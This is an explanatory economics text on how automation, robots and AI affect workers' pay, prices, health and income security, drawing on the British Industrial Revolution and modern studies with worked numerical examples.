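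*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found almost the same figure in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2020. After firms bought robots, the hourly pay of their workers in routine manual jobs fell by about 5.4% relative to similar workers elsewhere, and the pay of their other workers rose by 3.4%. Part of this difference arose because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do. When the study followed the same individuals over time, the effects shrank to a loss of about 1%, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and a gain of 1.5%.

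The Dutch figures probably miss some of the harm. They cover only the first year after people lose their jobs, and Dutch law makes dismissals difficult. Robots also affected people at firms that didn't buy any. Total hours worked at these firms were 6% lower where competitors' use of robots was one standard deviation higher.

### Artificial intelligence and pay

Workers' share of US nonfarm business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, summarising a CNBC report. Real wages and salaries were 0.4% lower in June than a year earlier. Neither figure shows that AI was responsible. Pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and hiring has shifted from technology and professional services to lower-paying jobs in restaurants, hotels and health care.

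The investment firm Apollo makes the clearest claim of an effect on pay in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), which compares occupations before and after 2023. Real pay grew by 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Apollo estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, but found no significant effect on employment. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that low earners lost the most.

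Only 11 of the 321 occupations with usable data count as highly exposed. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, told CNBC that this is too few for a convincing result. He also pointed out that a gap can open without anybody's pay falling. If AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other kinds of work and raise pay there, so programmers fall behind. Technology companies had also hired too many people earlier, and demand for programmers cooled markedly after the pandemic, which would hold down their pay with or without AI.

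Other studies give a mixed picture. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that AI was associated with faster wage growth before chatbots arrived, but that this advantage has since weakened markedly. Workers in jobs exposed to AI also switch employers less often than they used to, and changing jobs is a common way to get a raise. Mallett (2026), in *AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report*, describes research that found AI has had no noticeable effect on jobs or wages since 2019.

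AI may be affecting people at the start of their careers first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice and judgement. The researchers say the data alone can't show how much of this AI caused. Acemoglu told CNBC that there is still no convincing evidence of a large wage effect on any group or industry, but that evidence on entry-level jobs is growing. He expects the damage in the United States to be mostly lower pay, because a weak safety net forces people who lose a job to take another quickly.

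Exposure to a technology doesn't determine whether pay rises or falls. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their pay rose by 39%, whereas employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, leaving work that fewer people could do, but took over the inventory clerks' more skilled tasks, leaving work that almost anyone could do. Whether AI removes the easy or the difficult part of a job may therefore matter more for pay than how much of the job it removes.

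Who gains and who loses also depends on how easily people can change occupation. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* explains that when moving is easy, displaced workers spread into other jobs and everyone shares the shock. If moving is difficult, pay can fall in the exposed occupations while the economy as a whole gains.

### Whose prices fall

The formula at the start of this section uses each household's own spending, and households with different incomes buy different things. Xavier Jaravel's *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019) used US shop scanner data from 2004 to 2015 and found that prices rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones. As the number of rich customers grew, firms introduced more new products for them, such as organic food and craft beer, and competition from these products held down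 the prices of existing ones. To check this, Jaravel used changes in the population's characteristics, such as age and education, that altered demand without affecting production costs. Where demand grew faster, more new products appeared and prices rose less.

A gap of 0.65 points a year adds up to nearly 7% over ten years, but it applies only to groceries and similar goods. If these goods made up 15% of spending and other prices rose equally for everyone, the gap in the overall cost of living would be about 0.1 points a year, or about 1% after ten years.

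Other studies of the same kind of data also find that prices rose faster for poorer households. Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl, in *Inflation at the Household Level* (2017), found that between 2004 and 2013 prices rose 33% for households with incomes under $20,000 and 25% for those with more than $100,000. Much of the variation between households came from paying different prices for the same kinds of product, which an index misses if it only gives each group its own basket. David Argente and Munseob Lee, in *Cost of Living Inequality during the Great Recession* (2021), estimated that inflation from 2008 to 2013 was 0.85 percentage points a year higher for the poorest quarter of households than for the richest. Jaravel's *Distributional Consumer Price Indices* (2024) covers all spending and estimates that real income inequality rose about 45% more between 2002 and 2019 when these differences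 in inflation are taken into account.

None of this shows that automation favours the rich as consumers, because Jaravel's explanation concerns new products, while automation mostly makes existing products cheaper. Joachim Hubmer found in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) that richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products, such as private schooling and restaurant meals. Automation raises the relative price of these products, so through relative prices alone it should help poorer households more. But poorer households also spend a larger share of their budgets on rent, which machines do little to lower.

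### The compensation test

Economists often judge a change with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually compensate them.

Suppose 100,000 households each spend $2,500 a year on the product in the example, or $250 million in total. Machines replace 1,000 workers who were paid $50,000 each, or $50 million in total, which is a fifth of the cost. All of the workers find other jobs that pay 5% less. The table compares the so-so machine from earlier, which is only 3% cheaper than the workers, with one that is 30% cheaper.

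| | Machine 30% cheaper | Machine 3% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for each buyer | $150 | $15 |
| Total saving for buyers | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| Total loss of pay | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Passes the test? | Yes | No |

With the better machine, the other 99,000 buyers could fully compensate the displaced workers by paying about $24 each, and each buyer would still be $126 better off. The change passes the test whether or not they pay, but if they don't, each displaced worker is $2,350 a year worse off.

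Caselli and Manning point out that a government could make everyone better off by taxing the workers who gain and paying those who lose, without a special tax on robots. They assume that such taxes don't change how much anyone produces, but real taxes usually do. Humlum concludes that a robot tax would be an ineffective and costly way to help production workers. A temporary one would mainly lead firms to delay adopting robots until it expired.

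Governments also have trouble finding the people to compensate. The 1,000 workers in the example are easy to identify, but someone whose employer shrank because a rival bought robots is harder to find, and so is a graduate whom nobody hired. The United States had a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, that offered retraining and income support to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It did not cover people who lost their jobs to machines, and it stopped accepting new applications in July 2022. Even for trade, research by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on competition from China suggests that extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of the income that the hardest-hit areas lost.

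Hicks defended the test without requiring that winners compensate losers. He argued that if a society accepts every change that passes, different people will gain and lose each time, and almost everyone will probably come out ahead in the long run. This works if the losses are spread fairly randomly, but in the United States since 1980 they have fallen repeatedly on the same groups, above all men without a college degree. Age also matters, because a person who loses 5% of their pay at 55 has few years left to benefit from later automation.

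## The Industrial Revolution as a test case

Britain from about 1770 to 1870 is the longest test of the argument. Machines took over spinning, then weaving, then many other tasks, and historians have reconstructed prices, wages, profits and death rates for most of that century.

### Cotton prices

Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and other spinning machines soon followed, but weavers kept working by hand until the nineteenth century. In *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, Harley collected prices from the account books of cotton firms. The table splits the price of a standard piece of cloth into the cost of the raw cotton and the amounts added by spinning and weaving. The figures are in shillings (20 to the pound), adjusted for inflation.

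| Years | Raw cotton | Spinning | Weaving | Price of the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–85 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 | 49.0 |
| 1796–1800 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| 1811–15 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 19.5 |
| 1826–30 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

The price of the cloth fell by 80% in about 45 years, and cheaper spinning accounts for three-quarters of the fall. Spinning had made up 64% of the price and became 92% cheaper, which lowers the total by 59% under the earlier rule for unit cost. Few machines since have cut so large a share of a product's cost by so much. Most of the remaining fall came from cheaper raw cotton, which owed much to the cotton gin and to slave labour in the American South.

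Buyers eventually got nearly all of the saving. Arkwright and his partners made large profits for more than a decade under the patent. Rivals began to copy the machine before the patent lapsed in the early 1780s, and yarn prices then fell quickly. By 1787 British manufacturers were asking the government for help because some Indian cloth was selling for 20% less than they could afford to charge. Harley also found that the profits of three firms between the 1770s and the 1810s swung sharply but averaged no more than a normal return for the risk. All three firms were successful and many of their competitors failed, so the industry's average profit was probably lower.

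The early prices are somewhat uncertain. *Factory costs, market prices, and Indian calicos* (1999), a comment on Harley's earlier research, distinguishes the factory costs in the figures for 1779 to 1798 from full market prices. If the early figures are too low, prices fell even more than the figures show.

Cheaper cotton had a limited effect on living standards because working families spent most of their money on food and rent. If a family spent 5% of its income on cotton cloth, the 80% fall in price saved it 4% of its income.

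### The handloom weavers

Cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. The table gives figures from Allen (2017), *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers in cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | none | 37,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
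| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average about 1.35 times a labourer's wage, 93% more than they would have earned at the 1768 ratio. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer who had grown up in a weaving family, later remembered some of these years as "the golden age of this great trade", when families with several earners at several looms brought home up to 120 shillings a week. By the mid-nineteenth century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver.

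Handloom weavers' pay had already fallen far below its peak by 1820, when people still wove nine-tenths of the cloth by hand, so the power loom did not start this collapse. Harley attributes the early decline to the many workers high wages had drawn into weaving and to the Napoleonic Wars, which closed export markets. Power looms began to push prices down in the 1820s, and handloom weavers' earnings kept falling even in good years for the industry.

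Allen argues that weavers' high pay brought the power loom into use. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good weaver. At golden-age wages, a piece of cloth cost 300 pence to make by hand, and Allen calculates that a power loom could match that cost at 33 passes a minute. Had weavers still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, which inventors reached only around 1820. This resembles the finding that American firms first automated the jobs that paid a wage premium.

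The calculation depends on mill costs from 1815 onwards, which Allen projected back to earlier years, but events in Ireland support it. Power looms needed minor changes to weave linen, yet manufacturers in Ulster, where a weaver earned about a shilling a day, kept using handlooms in the 1840s. Famine and emigration then reduced the number of workers, wages rose, and power weaving grew rapidly in the 1850s.

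Women who spun at home had lost their work a generation earlier, also after a period of high pay. Allen estimates that spinning for the wool industry employed most of the women in England by 1770, and argues that their rising earnings had made the first spinning machines worth developing. When machines made yarn cheaply, farm labourers had to support their families without their wives' earnings, even where their own wages had not changed, so a series of men's wages does not show the loss.

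### The dispute over real wages

The modern debate is about when the Industrial Revolution made workers better off, according to the online encyclopedia Econlib. Most optimists think that living standards were rising by the 1820s at the latest, and pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s. In the best-known optimistic estimate, from 1983, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated that manual workers' real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851. Charles Feinstein's 1998 series rises by only 12% between 1780 and 1840.

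The historian Gregory Clark revived the optimistic case in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). He used building workers' wages and found no trend in real wages before 1800. After that, his series rises faster than Feinstein's, and he has argued that workers' incomes grew more than output per person.

These series differ mainly in their price indexes, where small annual differences compound. If Feinstein's index overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year, the true rise in real wages over those 60 years would be 51% instead of 12%. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared the two indexes item by item and built a third from the better components of each. Some of Clark's price data improved on Feinstein's, but the combined index and the resulting growth in real wages were much closer to Feinstein's.

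Clark's and Feinstein's indices differ partly because they measured house rents differently. Clark used rents from newly let property, while Feinstein used the assessed value of all property. Both series rise by about the same amount between 1770 and 1860, but rents on newly let property rise first when prices are rising, so Clark's index shows more of the inflation early in the period and less of it later.

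### Engels' pause

Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) compares real wages with output per worker in Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The table gives his yearly growth rates.

| Period | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
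| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

The owners of capital gained during the pause. By Allen's estimates, the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share of national income doubled from 20% to 40%, while the shares of both workers and landowners fell.

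Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. Inventions made workers more productive, but each job also needed machines, a workplace, roads and a house in a growing town. Labour was a poor substitute for these, with an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.2. Demand for capital therefore pushed up its return, as in the earlier example where a higher cost of capital turned a wage gain into a loss.

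The higher profits eventually ended the pause. Working families saved almost nothing on average, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents. When capital and land each received 20% of national income, these rates imply savings of 6.7% of income. When capital received 40% and land 10%, they imply 9.2%. The extra saving financed more capital, and by about 1850 the capital stock was growing fast enough for wages to keep up with productivity.

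To test this, Allen simulated the British economy from 1770 to 1913. He chose rates of technical progress that made the model match actual output, and calibrated it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the pause in wage growth, which he had not built in. When he removed population growth, real wages rose with output and the pause disappeared. Wages stagnated in the model partly because a fast-growing population had to be equipped with capital, and not because of machines alone.

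Other historians blame the slow growth in wages on events such as bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high until 1846. Allen's model fits the data well without them, but they may still have mattered, since more than one cause could produce the same slow growth. The model also assumes that only property owners save, so it can't show whether taxes or foreign loans could have paid for the capital with less hardship for workers.

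The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2023) gives the main challenge to this account in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages. But he finds that labour's share of national income changed little, because wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made instead of what they consumed. A worker's wage could double when measured in cloth and stay the same when measured in bread. On this view, workers lost out because the goods they bought did not become as cheap as the goods they made, and owners' share of income grew little.

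Allen had considered whether relative prices could explain the shift to profits. He found that they couldn't explain all of it, because labour's share also fell in current prices, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. His inflation-adjusted figures show a larger fall, from about 60% to 50%. Workers could buy little more in either case, so the disagreement matters mainly for explaining why they gained so little.

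The size of the gap is also uncertain. The think tank ITIF (2020), which promotes new technology, cites figures from an earlier version of Crafts's paper in which wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820. Labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year until 1830, so there were few gains to share. ITIF has since objected to commentators who present Engels' pause as settled history when they warn about AI.

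The British population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries such growth had tended to push wages down. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slightly rising wages may be a good outcome given this growth. In Allen's model, too, the economy does not grow if productivity keeps growing only at its pre-industrial rate.

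### Death rates, heights and hours of work

Real wages don't measure how industrial towns affected health. The table shows life expectancy at birth, in years, from estimates by the historian Robert Woods that appear in slides for a Bank of England event.

| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
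| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, yet the national figure hardly changed in 50 years because so many people moved to the places where lives were shortest. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. In the 1860s a child born in a large town could expect to live 13.5 years less than one born in the countryside, mostly because more infants and small children died.

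Conditions were worse between the two dates. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998) that life expectancy in large provincial towns fell to about 30 in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen's explanation of the pause accounts for some of this decline. Capital was scarce, so builders put up towns as cheaply as they could, and many streets had no sewers or clean water.

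Adult height is another measure of living standards, because hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, in *Height, Health and History* (1990), used military records and found that the average height of British recruits rose until those born around the 1820s, then fell in the next generation. John Komlos analysed similar records and concluded that heights were already falling in the late eighteenth century.

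Part of the disagreement arises because the army rejected men below a minimum height and changed the minimum as its need for men changed. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records. A harder problem is that the recruits were volunteers. Suppose men with good job prospects average 170 cm and men with poor prospects 165 cm. If equal numbers of each enlist, the average recruit is 167.5 cm tall. If jobs become plentiful and only one recruit in ten comes from the first group, the average drops to 165.5 cm, although nobody has become shorter. Researchers can therefore mistake the effect of a better job market for a decline in health.

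Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz reviewed many such studies in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017) and found that heights fell during industrialisation mainly in non-random samples, such as volunteer soldiers. This makes the fall in British heights weak evidence of worsening health. Death rates are better evidence because they don't depend on who volunteers.

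Hans-Joachim Voth studied court records in which witnesses described what they had been doing at particular times, and concluded that the working year also lengthened, largely because people stopped taking Mondays and religious holidays off. Allen did not adjust his output figures for this, so some of the 46% rise in output per worker came from extra work. If the working year became 15% longer, output per hour rose by 27%. Day wages don't reflect the lost rest either. Someone who works 300 days a year instead of 250 at the same daily wage earns 20% more but has 50 fewer days of rest.

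Factories also lengthened the working day. Following Voth, Allen assumes that a handloom weaver worked 47.5 hours over a five-day week, excluding meals, and could decide when to stop. Power-loom mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, which was one reason Horrocks's slow loom could compete.

Many workers in the early spinning mills were children. When the manufacturers asked for help in 1787, they warned that a slump would mean "numerous children sent back to the hospitals and parishes from whence they came". Children had long worked on farms and in cottages, but factories made their work more regular. Jane Humphries, who studied more than 600 working-class autobiographies, found that boys in the early nineteenth century commonly started work at around ten. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week.

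### How long workers waited

Allen's growth rates imply that the wage growth workers saw depended heavily on when they were born. The average real wage did not change over a 30-year career that began in 1800, but it rose 29% over one that began in 1830 and 61% over one that began in 1860. Between 1780 and 1900, the average real wage grew 2.5-fold, nearly as much as output per worker, which grew 2.8-fold.

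Most people who worked through the pause did not live to see the later gains, and the average did not reflect what happened to some workers. A man who took up handloom weaving at 20 in 1815, near the end of the trade's golden age, was 50 by the time power looms wove 95% of the cloth.

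## Health and security after job loss

Real wages do not measure workers' health or how likely they are to lose their pay. Displaced workers can lose both health and security, and people who keep their jobs can also lose security if they have new reason to fear losing those jobs.

### Death rates after a mass layoff

Some of the best evidence on health comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which matched Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1991 with national death records up to 2006. The study followed men, in their late thirties on average, who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counted a man as displaced if he left that employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce the next year was at least 30% below its earlier peak.

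Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 in every 1,000 men who were not displaced. Over those seven years, the difference comes to about one extra death for every 100 displaced men. After adjusting for age and past earnings, Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that displaced men's death rates were 50% to 100% higher just after the job loss and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Losing a job close to retirement had little effect on death rates, perhaps because those men could soon draw pensions.

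A shrinking firm might dismiss its least healthy workers first, and their early deaths would have little to do with the layoff. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with similar men at stable firms. After scaling for the share who left, they found an effect of about the same size. They also dropped men who died in the year of the layoff, because a man who died while employed would look in the records like one who had lost his job.

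Lower pay may explain much of the long-run effect. Displaced men earned about 40% less than expected in the first year and about 15% less after 11 years. In the same data, men whose average earnings were 10% lower had death rates about 5% higher. If pay affects deaths at that rate, the long-run drop in pay accounts for half to three-quarters of the long-run rise in deaths, and the 5% pay cut in the earlier example would raise a worker's death rate by about 2.5%. The link between pay and deaths is a correlation, and a man who becomes depressed after a layoff may both earn less and die sooner. But deaths also rose more among men whose old industries and employers had paid unusually well, which is worrying because firms seem to automate such jobs first.

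These men had held steady jobs for years and lost them in a deep recession, mostly for reasons other than automation, so the figures may overstate the harm to a typical displaced worker. Sullivan and von Wachter cite European research that found higher death rates for up to four years after plant closures in Sweden, a small increase in Norway and none in Finland. European workers usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job, and they tend to lose less pay.

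### Robots and deaths in American counties

O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani's *Death by Robots?* (2022) compared death rates between 1993 and 2007 in American counties with different exposure to industrial robots, using a measure of exposure meant to exclude the effects of local events. Death rates among people aged 45 to 54 rose more in counties where exposure rose more. Deaths from overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all rose, though the pattern differed by age and sex.

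One more robot per 1,000 workers meant about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The number of robots rose by about one per 1,000 workers over the study period. About 550 of every 100,000 men that age died each year, so the increase for men is about 1.5%. If the estimates hold nationwide, they imply about 2,500 extra deaths a year among the country's roughly 21 million men and 21 million women in the age group.

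Deaths among displaced workers alone probably don't explain the county estimate. *Robots and Jobs* estimates that each robot eliminates six jobs, so one more robot per 1,000 workers would eliminate about 0.6% of jobs. Even if death rates doubled among everyone who lost a job, the overall death rate would rise by only about 0.6%. Middle-aged men may have lost more than their share of the jobs, and robots may also have harmed people who kept theirs by lowering pay and making towns poorer. If these effects don't make up the difference, the county estimate is too high.

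*Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, an earlier paper by the same team (Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien), attributes 12% of the rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007 to robots. (Penn LDI's summary instead reports a 12% rise in overdose deaths.) The paper also finds that robots account for 22% of the rise in applications for one federal disability benefit and 12% for another between 2000 and 2007. The number of people receiving the benefits did not rise, because most of the extra applicants did not qualify.

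### Deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide

Case and Deaton (2023), in *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults*, compared Americans with and without a four-year college degree. From 1992 to 2010, death rates fell for both groups, but faster for graduates. From 2010 to 2019, they kept falling for graduates and rose for non-graduates. At 2021 death rates, a 25-year-old with a degree could expect to live 8.5 years longer than one without.

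Case and Deaton call deaths from overdoses, alcoholic liver disease and suicide "deaths of despair". They blame the loss of good jobs for people without degrees, and the damage this did to marriages and communities. But they did not try to link particular job losses to particular deaths. The gap in death rates between people with and without degrees also widened for all 13 broad causes of death they examined, so despair cannot fully explain it.

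In *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?*, Ruhm argues that the overdose epidemic comes mainly from the supply of drugs. In his preferred estimates, changes in local economic conditions explain less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths from 1999 to 2015. The groups most at risk also changed over time in line with changes in the price and availability of drugs.

Americans who moved to a county with 20% more opioid abuse became 6% more likely to abuse opioids themselves, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *What’s Causing the Epidemic in Drug-Related Deaths among Whites?* This suggests that about 30% of the difference between counties comes from the place itself. Much of the rest may come from the circumstances people bring with them.

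Case and Deaton replied in *Deaths of despair redux* (2018) that Ruhm had rejected a theory they did not hold. They had themselves tested and rejected the idea that economic decline over some years explains the deaths. Their own theory is that disadvantage builds up over a lifetime, and that each generation of people without degrees has fared worse than the one before. Comparing recent changes between counties can't rule this out, but a theory about slow change across generations is also hard to test in any other way.

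The two sides' estimates are closer than their language suggests. Ruhm attributes less than 10% of the rise in drug deaths to the economy, and the robot researchers attribute 12% of an earlier rise to robots, leaving nearly nine-tenths to other causes. Lost work and cheap drugs could also reinforce each other. If so, robots should have done the most harm where doctors prescribed the most opioids. The robot researchers' earlier paper found the reverse, but the announcement of the published version seems to support this prediction, so the question remains unsettled.

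Comparisons with other countries also suggest that automation alone is not enough to cause such an epidemic. Germany has more robots per worker than the United States. Yet *Educational inequalities in deaths of despair in 14 OECD countries*, a study covering 2013 to 2019, found that the United States would gain the most from ending these deaths. American men would gain 1.4 years of life, against an average of 0.6. Case and Deaton note that many European countries have welfare systems that help people who lose work to trade or machines. The American pattern has changed since they first described it among middle-aged white people. *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair*, a 2026 review, reports that the rates are now higher among Black than white Americans, and highest among Native Americans.

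### Fewer injuries and longer lives

Robots often take over heavy or dangerous work. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used injury reports from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011, mostly in hazardous industries. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers in an area meant about 1.2 fewer injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, and 1.75 fewer in manufacturing. These are rates per worker, so a drop in factory employment alone would not explain the decline.

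The same increase in robots raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and reported days of poor mental health by 15%. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Gihleb and colleagues found no effect on suicide. The injury figures cover people who still had jobs, while the death figures cover everyone in the area, including former factory workers.

In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers over time and found that robots reduced disability by about 5%, with no significant effect on mental health or life satisfaction. They think this is mainly because few Germans lost their jobs to robots. Factories retrained many of their workers, and employment shifted to services mostly because young people started their careers there.

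Fatal accidents may have increased with robot use in the United States. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* that a 10% increase in robot exposure reduced non-fatal injuries by 0.9% but raised fatal ones by 1.3%. This amounts to about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year between 1996 and 2010, or nearly 800 injuries avoided for each extra death. Hospital stays also fell overall in areas with more robots, but young people benefited most, and people over 45 tended to do worse.

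Results have been better in Europe and China. ITIF (2025) describes a study of manufacturing in 18 European countries, where 10% more robots per worker meant 2% fewer injuries and 0.07% fewer deaths. According to VoxDev, Chinese cities with more exposure to robots had fewer serious accidents and deaths at work between 2013 and 2019. Even in the United States, the 42 extra deaths at work are far fewer than the 2,500 extra deaths implied by the county estimate, so the main threat to life is probably outside the factory.

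Medical technology has lengthened lives by far more than any of these effects. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 74 years in 1980 to about 79 in 2014, partly because of better drugs, scans and surgery. Little of this technology was automation, since a new cancer drug doesn't take over anyone's task, although machines make drugs and laboratory tests cheaper to produce. Death rates fell faster for college graduates than for people without degrees, who were also more likely to lose work to machines.

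### AI and workers' wellbeing

The evidence on AI is newer and less consistent. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella followed German workers in a long-running survey and compared occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after 2015, when firms began to use it more. *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (IZA, 2023) reported their first results, which showed that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives and more worried about their job security, though their mental health had not changed.

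The result changed when the study was published in a journal in 2025. A 2026 *Letter to the editor* of a health journal cites the German data as showing no significant harm to wellbeing and possibly better self-rated health. A conclusion that changes this much between versions isn't strong evidence in either direction. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots arrived.

*AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) compared workers in Finland who used AI with otherwise similar workers who didn't. Users were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress, an increase of about a quarter. They also did more unpaid work and became more intensely absorbed in their jobs, but they did not feel less secure. The comparison can't rule out that people with heavy workloads are quicker to take up AI. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (October 2026) surveyed more than 8,000 employees in the European Union.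 Workers exposed to AI, including software that assigns their work or tracks them, felt slightly less financially secure and less satisfied with life.

On average, American workers surveyed in March 2026 estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). People who used AI at work put the chance at 25%, and those who used it for more hours worried more.

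Hartley and colleagues found no significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. Firms can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that young workers' employment has fallen mainly where people use AI more to automate work than to assist with it. But the fall is smaller after allowing for education, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI.

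### What an insecure income costs

Fear of losing a job harms even people who never lose one. Economists measure the harm from an uncertain income by finding the smaller, certain income that a person would consider just as good. The difference between the average of the uncertain income and this certain income is the most the person would pay for security.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and has a 10% chance each year of losing the job, which would cut that year's income by 40% to $30,000, about the first-year drop in Pennsylvania. Income then averages $48,000. The equally good steady income is

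1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ $50,000 + 0.1 ÷ $30,000) = $46,875

so insecurity costs the worker $1,125 a year, on top of the $2,000 lost on average. The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved. This corresponds to a value of 2 for σ, the preference for steady consumption in the earlier model by Moll and colleagues. With σ at 1 the cost of insecurity would be about $490, and with σ at 4 it would be about $2,900.

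Unemployment insurance moves money from good years to bad ones. Suppose it replaces half of the lost pay, or $10,000, and everyone pays a premium equal to the average payout. If the risk of a bad year is 10%, the premium is $1,000, so a worker has $49,000 in a good year and $39,000 in a bad one. The table compares this with having no insurance and with a 20% risk.

| Yearly chance of losing the job | Average income | Equally good steady income, without insurance | Equally good steady income, with insurance | Cost of insecurity, without insurance | Cost of insecurity, with insurance |
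|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $48,000 | $46,875 | $47,775 | $1,125 | $225 |
| 20% | $46,000 | $44,118 | $45,600 | $1,882 | $400 |

The insurance replaces only half of the lost pay but removes about four-fifths of the harm from insecurity, because the last few thousand dollars of a large loss hurt the most. It does not make up for the pay that workers lose on average, because the premiums offset the payouts.

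The survey average of a 20% chance over two years is about 10 points a year. A worker in this example who added that to the ordinary risk would move from the first row to the second, which is as bad as a pay cut of about $2,760 without insurance or about $2,180 with it. The 6% rise in real income from economy-wide automation in the earlier example would be worth about $3,000 to this worker, so the added risk would cancel out most of the gain. If the fear is groundless, the worker keeps the pay but may still have spent less and saved more than necessary. Hartley and colleagues cite research showing that workers cut their spending when they expect a layoff.

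The example leaves out savings and a partner's earnings, which reduce the harm. It also treats the loss as lasting a single year, whereas the displaced men in Pennsylvania still earned about 15% less after 11 years. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover that lower pay. Most American states replace about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, for no more than about six months. Wage insurance would cover more of the loss by paying part of the gap between the old wage and the new one. Critics of more generous benefits usually argue that they give people less reason to take a new job quickly.

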